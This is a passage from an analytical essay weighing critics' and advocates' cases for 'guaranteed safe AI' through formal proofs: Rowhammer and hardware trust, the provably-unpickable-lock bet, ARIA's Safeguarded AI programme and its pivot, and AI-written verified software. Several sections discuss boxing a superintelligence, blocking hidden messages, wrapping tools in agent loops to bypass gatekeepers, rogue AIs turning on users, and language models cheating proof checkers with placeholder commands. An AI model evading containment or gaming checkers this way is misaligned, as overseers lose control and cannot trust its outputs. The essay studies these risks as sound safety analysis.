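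Omohundro proposes extending the proofs to hardware. He shows why this is necessary with Rowhammer, an attack on memory chips. Programmers assume that a memory cell keeps its value until a program changes it, but in densely packed chips, repeatedly reading one row of cells can flip bits in the next row. Attackers can use this to steal cryptographic keys. A correct proof about the software doesn't prevent the attack, because it makes the same assumption about memory. Omohundro would model the chip's physics and have AI rewrite programs so that they never access memory in patterns that cause these flips. This is plausible for Rowhammer because engineers know about it, but an undiscovered physical effect could defeat the next proof in the same way, unless the physics used in the model already includes it.

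People also have to build and maintain the machine as the design requires. In 2024, a container ship lost power and destroyed the Francis Scott Key Bridge in Baltimore, killing six people. Omohundro cited this as a failure of safety engineering, and a commenter objected that a proof about the ship's design would cover only the first of many steps. Managers would also have to keep safety features they could save money by removing, shipyards would have to build what the engineers drew, and crews would have to follow the maintenance manual, on some 60,000 ships. Omohundro replied that trustworthy digital records could show where each component came from and how its owners had maintained it. Such records would make cheating harder, but they are only as accurate as the inspections and sensors that supply them.

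The last of Dickson's five challenges concerns people who receive a proof from somebody else. If a DNA synthesiser comes with a proof of its safety, the buyer can check the logic, but she also needs to know that her machine matches the one described in the proof. It might have a faulty transistor or a back door. To find out, she might have to take it apart down to its smallest components, using confidential designs that would also be useful to an attacker. If the product is an online chatbot, she can't inspect the machine it runs on at all. Dickson concludes that such proofs would need intensive and continuous physical inspection, which undermines the claim by Dalrymple and colleagues that the proofs require "minimal trust".

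As a partial answer, Tegmark and Omohundro propose sealed hardware that detects tampering and erases its own cryptographic keys. Such a chip could sign a statement of exactly which program it was running, and a customer could compare that program with the one in the proof instead of taking the chatbot company's word for it. She would still have to trust the chip's manufacturer and trust that the sensors detect every method of tampering. Dickson is right that considerable trust remains, though it may be easier to check a few chip factories than every machine that uses their chips.

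Ammann has since acknowledged much the same problem. In the 2026 thesis, she writes that anyone who did not produce a proof needs good reason to believe that it "actually pertains to the system in question". She suggests building on research into secure supply chains and confidential computing, and says it needs further work. She also offers evidence that the gap between proof and machine can be small enough to be acceptable. Components such as seL4, a formally verified operating-system kernel, withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a crewed helicopter.

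### The unpickable lock

In 2024, Omohundro and Goldhaber suggested that someone design a "provably unpickable" mechanical lock by simulating both the lock and the ways of picking it. This would test both whether safety can be specified and whether the proof holds for a real machine. Hatfield-Dodds called the idea "a beautifully compact crux for the overall approach" and offered to bet that nobody would attempt it, or that the attempt would fail. Goldhaber accepted, and they agreed that Hatfield-Dodds would stake $10,000 against Goldhaber's $1,000.

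Hatfield-Dodds wins the bet at the end of 2026 unless there is a formally verified lock design, with a proof that nobody can pick the lock mechanically, and at least three physical copies that match the design. The design must allow at least a thousand different keys, each for a lock that can't be picked. If the locks exist, experts get the design in advance and have until the end of 2027 to try to pick them, for example at the hacker conference Defcon. Goldhaber wins if credible attempts fail, and Hatfield-Dodds wins if one succeeds. If nobody makes a credible attempt, or if it is unclear whether anyone produced the locks, each man gives half his stake to charity.

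Goldhaber at first questioned the need for three copies, since even one verified lock would be an important experiment. Hatfield-Dodds pointed out that somebody might bend a part a few hours into the contest, and Goldhaber agreed.

They did not agree on a definition of picking. One commenter wanted them to discuss whether a custom-built device would count, as long as it wasn't a robot arm that took the key from Hatfield-Dodds's pocket. Another replied that any definition would have unforeseen holes and that finding a good one was much of what the project was supposed to achieve, so he or she preferred to let an arbiter judge whether the definition in the eventual proof was adequate. The two men chose a forum moderator as arbiter, and he said he would probably defer to a vote of the team that runs the forum.

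A lock with no formal proof behind it shows why the definition matters. Hackaday's *Defeating The [Works By Design]’s Unpickable Lock* (2026) describes a lock that carries the key inside the mechanism before testing it. A lockpicker known as Lock Noob inserted a blank key and turned it gently, so that the pins marked where the metal was too high. He filed those places down and tried again, and after more than an hour the lock opened. He used no pick, and he tore the top of a small plastic pin. Hackaday notes that some people would still call the lock unpickable because the attack took so long and required knowledge of the possible key depths.

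The bet's terms raise a similar question. If the lock had only a thousand possible keys, someone could open it within 17 hours by trying one a minute. The claim that nobody can open it without being given the right key would then be false, so it couldn't be proved. A designer might instead prove that an attacker can do no better than guess. Omohundro suggests separating the part of the lock that reads the key from the part that checks it, so that the attacker learns nothing from the pins. The designer would then need enough possible keys to make guessing impractical.

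At odds of ten to one, Goldhaber would break even with about a 9% chance of winning. By April 2025, he had told Hatfield-Dodds that his probability was below 10%, because he had expected at least one relevant project to start within six months and none had, but he did not concede. As of early December 2026, less than a month before the first deadline, there is no sign that anyone has designed such a lock, let alone built three. Hatfield-Dodds will probably win, but if he wins because nobody tried, the result will be weak evidence about whether a provably unpickable lock is possible.

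## Whether it can be built in time and compete

### Checking the output instead of the network

Hatfield-Dodds doubts that anyone can find the necessary proofs, because the weights of a neural network, the numbers it learns in training, are "just completely intractable to reason about". Even a small language model has a few billion of them, far more than verification tools can handle. Computers also round numbers, so a proof that assumes exact arithmetic describes a slightly different network. Rounding can make a result depend on the order of operations. In a common 64-bit format, (10^16 + 1) − 10^16 gives 0, while (10^16 − 10^16) + 1 gives 1. Chips that run large models may add the same numbers in a different order each time, and so give different answers to the same question.

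Omohundro replied that a proof can cover every result that rounding could produce. Critics expect the bounds to be too loose to be informative for large networks, but for those networks he and davidad would ask for proofs only about their outputs.

In *Alignment with Awakening*, a July 2026 interview on The Cognitive Revolution, davidad compared unsafe AI to uranium, which engineers use inside a containment vessel. The AI works in a sealed container, where it produces a piece of software, perhaps including small single-purpose neural networks, and proves that the software meets a specification. People then take out the software and leave the AI inside.

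As with proofs, checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. Davidad's example is a differential equation, such as the one for the flow of a liquid. Solving it may be very hard, but if a neural network proposes a solution, a program can put it into the equation and calculate the difference between the two sides, and nobody has to know how the network found it. I think this reply defeats the objection about weights, as long as the product is simple enough to verify.

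### What unproved AI would do better

One commenter told Omohundro that requiring such products would be "cripplingly uncompetitive", even after a massive effort to improve verification. Hatfield-Dodds has the same objection to replacing machine learning with explicit software. Such software couldn't recognise a pedestrian in a photograph, for example, because nobody can write down which arrangements of pixels show one. He is happy to use ordinary software where it does better, but somebody still has to deal with the risks of the AI that does everything else.

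Tegmark conjectures that as networks become more intelligent, they will be able to turn more of what they know into programs, leaving less and less that can't be converted. He notes that cats can't write code, while people can convert a modest fraction of their knowledge. If Yoshua Bengio discovered a new way to fly a rocket to the space station, Tegmark says, people would ask him to write the code and then verify it, rather than have him fly the rocket himself. But a rocket is a favourable case because engineers already know the equations it obeys. Greater intelligence may not help as much with other kinds of knowledge, since people are far more intelligent than cats and still can't write down how they recognise a face.

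Like Ammann, davidad would guard against hidden messages by giving a boxed superintelligence only problems with a single right answer. To get a design for a protective mask, people would specify its cost, weight and efficiency, then add perhaps fifty tie-breakers, such as the smoothest possible shape. He told The Cognitive Revolution that tasks people could specify this way generate about 5 to 12% of GDP. This is a guess, and a looser rule that accepted any safe answer would cover more. By his estimate, a company that kept to his rule would leave at least 88% of the economy to its rivals. It might do well within its own share, because customers such as power grid operators have good reason to pay for a proof.

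### A tool in a loop

Some advocates would avoid agents and build "tool AI", which answers questions but takes no actions. Hatfield-Dodds considers this unstable because, as soon as a company releases a tool, somebody can ask it for the best next action, written as commands for a robot, then carry out the commands and ask again. He says that "a trivial for-loop" is the only difference between a tool and an agent.

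Omohundro accepts that the conversion is easy and says that formal methods are a critical part of the answer. A gatekeeper that controls the robot blocks every command that lacks a valid proof, however many times the loop runs. But whoever writes the loop can choose a robot without a gatekeeper. Omohundro wrote that the problem would be simpler if powerful AI needed trillion-dollar data centres, which governments could regulate. He cited small models that are good at mathematics as a sign that AI running on a phone may be able to do harm. He therefore wants to protect the infrastructure itself, which requires the owner of every sufficiently dangerous machine to install a gatekeeper before somebody attacks it.

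### What AI has made faster

Dickson doubts that guaranteed safe AI can be built in time. He grants that AI will probably help with finding proofs, but thinks most of the difficulty comes earlier, in writing the model and the specification. Tegmark and Omohundro themselves worried that an AI might have to reach human level before it could turn all its knowledge into code, and some researchers think that would be too late. Dickson suspects that even human-level AI wouldn't be enough. Experts have spent millions of hours on problems like modelling biology, so he expects major help only from superintelligence.

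That last step is weak, because ten thousand AI experts working around the clock would put in about 88 million hours in a year. But they would still have to wait for laboratory experiments, which is a better reason to expect biology to lag behind mathematics.

Dickson was right that AI would help with proofs. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, tested language models on thousands of programming tasks. One task gives the model a specification for adding two binary numbers, and the model must write both the program and a proof. If the checker rejects its attempt, it gets the error messages and tries again, usually up to five attempts in all. The success rate across the tasks was 82% in Dafny, 44% in Verus (a verifier for the Rust language) and 27% in Lean. On the easier task of proving that existing Dafny code meets its specification, the best rate rose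 from 68% to 96% in about a year.

Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that writing proofs suits language models unusually well, because the checker rejects the proof if they "hallucinate nonsense". This is true as long as people check the right thing. Bursuc and colleagues had to screen out several ways of cheating, such as a Lean command that stands in for a missing proof. They also found a few specifications that a trivial program could satisfy.

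These results are already old. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* announced the first complete computer-checked proof of that theorem. The company's AI model, Claude, wrote the proof in 11 days, largely on its own, and proved 29,500 intermediate theorems along the way. Omohundro wrote in 2024 that several experts expected AI to prove theorems as well as a human with a PhD by 2026, and they seem to have been right.

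Software followed in October, when Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) described how Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Researchers from Anthropic and its partner Theorem started from fuzz tests, small programs that feed a library random data to see whether it crashes. They automatically converted each test into a specification covering all inputs below 64 megabytes, far too many to try one by one. Claude then had to prove that the program would always exit normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. The proofs cover 239 fuzz tests, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026).

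OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that the proofs total about 180 million lines. Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that the fuzz tests had missed.

For comparison, *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) reports that proving the seL4 kernel's 8,700 lines of C took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, or about two lines of C per person per working day. This comparison somewhat overstates Claude's achievement, because the seL4 proof shows that the kernel does what its specification says, while a library that never crashes can still return wrong answers. But Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's code for zlib, a compression format, follows the published standard. Even allowing for the difference, proofs clearly take much less work than they used to.

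The project is also some evidence against Dickson's objection about specifications, since nobody had to write 239 of them by hand. But engineers had already written the tests, and "does not crash" is a reasonable requirement for almost any program. The world model was easy too, because chip designers publish what each instruction does, whereas no comparable manual exists for a human cell.

Where people have to define something new, the work has moved much as Dickson expected. The company Succinct used Claude to formalise a result in cryptography. Its researchers report in *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* that the definitions and theorem statements, which people have to audit, were harder to write than the proofs. They spent most of their time revising Claude's definitions until a person could read them easily. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) likewise write in *The proof is in the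 spec* that the bottleneck has moved to specification and modelling. They work for a company that sells verification, so they have an interest in saying this, but Succinct's experience supports them.

### Models of the physical world

Guaranteed safe AI has no comparable results for physical or social systems. Davidad told The Cognitive Revolution that the programme's world-modelling work was "all theory for now". A document of several hundred pages on the mathematics was due in September 2026, and he expected useful tools at the end of 2027. The aim is to give engineers a common language for combining models they now write in different ways, such as differential equations for a machine and probabilities for its breakdowns.

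Some of this theory could make physical systems much easier to verify once somebody has modelled them. ARIA's *Funded projects* includes work on *supermartingale certificates*. To make one, an AI assigns a risk score of zero or more to every state of the system. The score must be at least 1 in every dangerous state, and it must not rise on average in the next step from any state. If both conditions hold, the chance of ever reaching a dangerous state is at most the starting state's score.

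Suppose a fault has a score of 1/1,024, and every minute it either disappears, which takes its score to 0, or its score doubles, with equal probability. The average score stays the same from one minute to the next. The fault becomes dangerous only if its score doubles ten times in a row, reaching 1, which has a probability of exactly 1/1,024. A checker needs to examine only one step from each state, even if the system runs for years. An AI can train a neural network to find suitable scores for a complicated system, but someone still has to supply the probabilities, and if they are wrong, the bound on the probability of danger may be wrong too.

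The application projects were supposed to test the whole approach on real systems. ARIA highlights SAILS, a project on medicine supply chains. Its researchers interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, built mathematical models of supply-chain processes and identified the most promising uses. They are now building and testing tools with companies. This shows that people in one industry can help to build such models, but ARIA doesn't report that anyone has proved a controller safe and put it to use.

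Davidad is more hopeful about infrastructure than about biology, because he thinks scientists already know the right laws at the scale of infrastructure. But he estimates that auditing a formal version of everything scientists know about the Earth would take thousands or even hundreds of thousands of scientists, with help from AI. Auditing a model of a single supply chain would take far fewer.

### ARIA changes course

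ARIA had set aside £18 million for a team to train AI systems specially for this kind of work. It cancelled the award in November 2025, shortly before applications closed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), davidad explained that every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected, so general-purpose AI would probably gain many of the necessary skills anyway. He had told colleagues that they would more likely than not choose no team, and the agency's chief technology officer asked whether to stop immediately.

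The money went into tools for writing models and checking proofs. As a demonstration, davidad favoured a formally verified firewall for the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control. He said AI was leaving less time to make a difference, and that software gives results faster than physical systems.

ARIA then cancelled its next round of funding for physical applications too, although existing projects could finish. It had hoped to show that giving people AI through a gatekeeper was much safer than giving them a general-purpose chatbot. This assumed that companies would not make the most dangerous AI openly available, and ARIA wrote that rapid progress had disproved that assumption.

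In the May 2026 thesis, Ammann made cybersecurity the initial focus. She wrote that "timely international consensus on a gatekeeper workflow has become less likely", so the programme would concentrate on making society more resilient. Physical systems and scientific models, such as those of epidemics and the climate, remain later goals. For the models, she suggested that it may be necessary to verify consistency instead of correctness. The programme is due to end in 2027.

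This concedes a lot to the critics on timing and adoption. ARIA no longer expects gatekeepers to control the most powerful AI in time. It has also started with software, where the critics already thought formal verification was useful. Dickson wanted engineers to keep verifying the code that runs critical infrastructure, and Hatfield-Dodds is "broadly a fan" of using AI to write verified software, as long as nobody treats it as a substitute for other work on AI safety.

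But ARIA cancelled the machine-learning award because AI was improving so quickly, which if anything makes proofs easier to find. It did not concede that physical systems are impossible to model or verify. The physical applications didn't fail a test either, because the larger round never took place. The cancellation therefore isn't evidence that the method doesn't work, though the advocates have lost their best early chance to show that it does.

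Ammann also leaves open how much AI will help. The method is meant to work without blind trust in the AI, but a checker that rejects bad proofs can't make an uncooperative AI look for good ones. She writes that the benefit still depends on how aligned and reliable the AI is.

### Davidad's change of view

In 2026, davidad handed the programme to Ammann and became its technical advisor. He told The Cognitive Revolution that all his work from 2022 to 2025 had assumed international coordination, in which everyone with enough computing power to be dangerous would use his method or an equivalent. "I don't think that's feasible anymore," he said. His main reason was a Reuters report about a Chinese project to end the country's dependence on ASML, the Dutch company whose machines make the most advanced chips. He argued that even if the project fails, China's leaders have enough reason to expect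 success that agreeing to slow down no longer makes sense for them. He still thinks China and the United States could agree to keep the most capable models away from the public.

The other problem was how long the OAA would take to build. When davidad wrote it in 2022, he expected it to be finished in 5 to 10 years, between 2027 and 2032. He recalls that Connor Leahy, who co-founded the AI company Conjecture, expected 30 to 60 years and thought the plan was hopeless. But davidad now thinks even 5 to 10 years is too slow. To prevent anyone from deploying an extremely dangerous superintelligence, he said, "it would need to have been ready now".

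Asked whether he still thought the plan was technically feasible, davidad answered, "I do, yeah", and explained that he had meant it was politically infeasible. He believes that people could build containers that a superintelligence couldn't escape for another 20 or 30 years, and could use it safely for narrow tasks whose specifications they can reliably audit.

He has also become much more optimistic about AI itself. He puts the chance of catastrophe below 5%, largely because recent models have struck him as increasingly wise. He admits that he can't pass this evidence on, so it gives others little reason to change their minds. He now expects many aligned AIs and some rogue ones, and wants the aligned ones to use formal tools to prove things to each other and defend against the rogue ones.

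Davidad says that if 20 AIs work together and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of turning against its users on a given day, a majority will never do so. That is right if they fail independently, because the chance of 11 or more failing on the same day is less than 1 in 10^27. But copies of one model may share a flaw. If they all fail together, the daily chance is still 1 in 1,000, or about 31% over a year. Davidad would reduce this risk by giving the AIs different instructions and using models from several companies. The original plan did not rely on the AIs failing independently, because it was designed for AIs that nobody trusts.

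He still expects a lot from verified software, since he thinks cyberattacks, unlike other kinds of attack, are fundamentally possible to defend against. For biological attacks, he used to propose verifying that a genetic sequence is harmless. He now suggests that AI could run automated factories that produce protective equipment, with a proof that they make nothing else. People could then accept the robots without worrying that they were building drones, because "we verified they only make masks". This avoids having to model a virus or a human body, but unlike the earlier proposal, it would not prevent anyone from making the virus.
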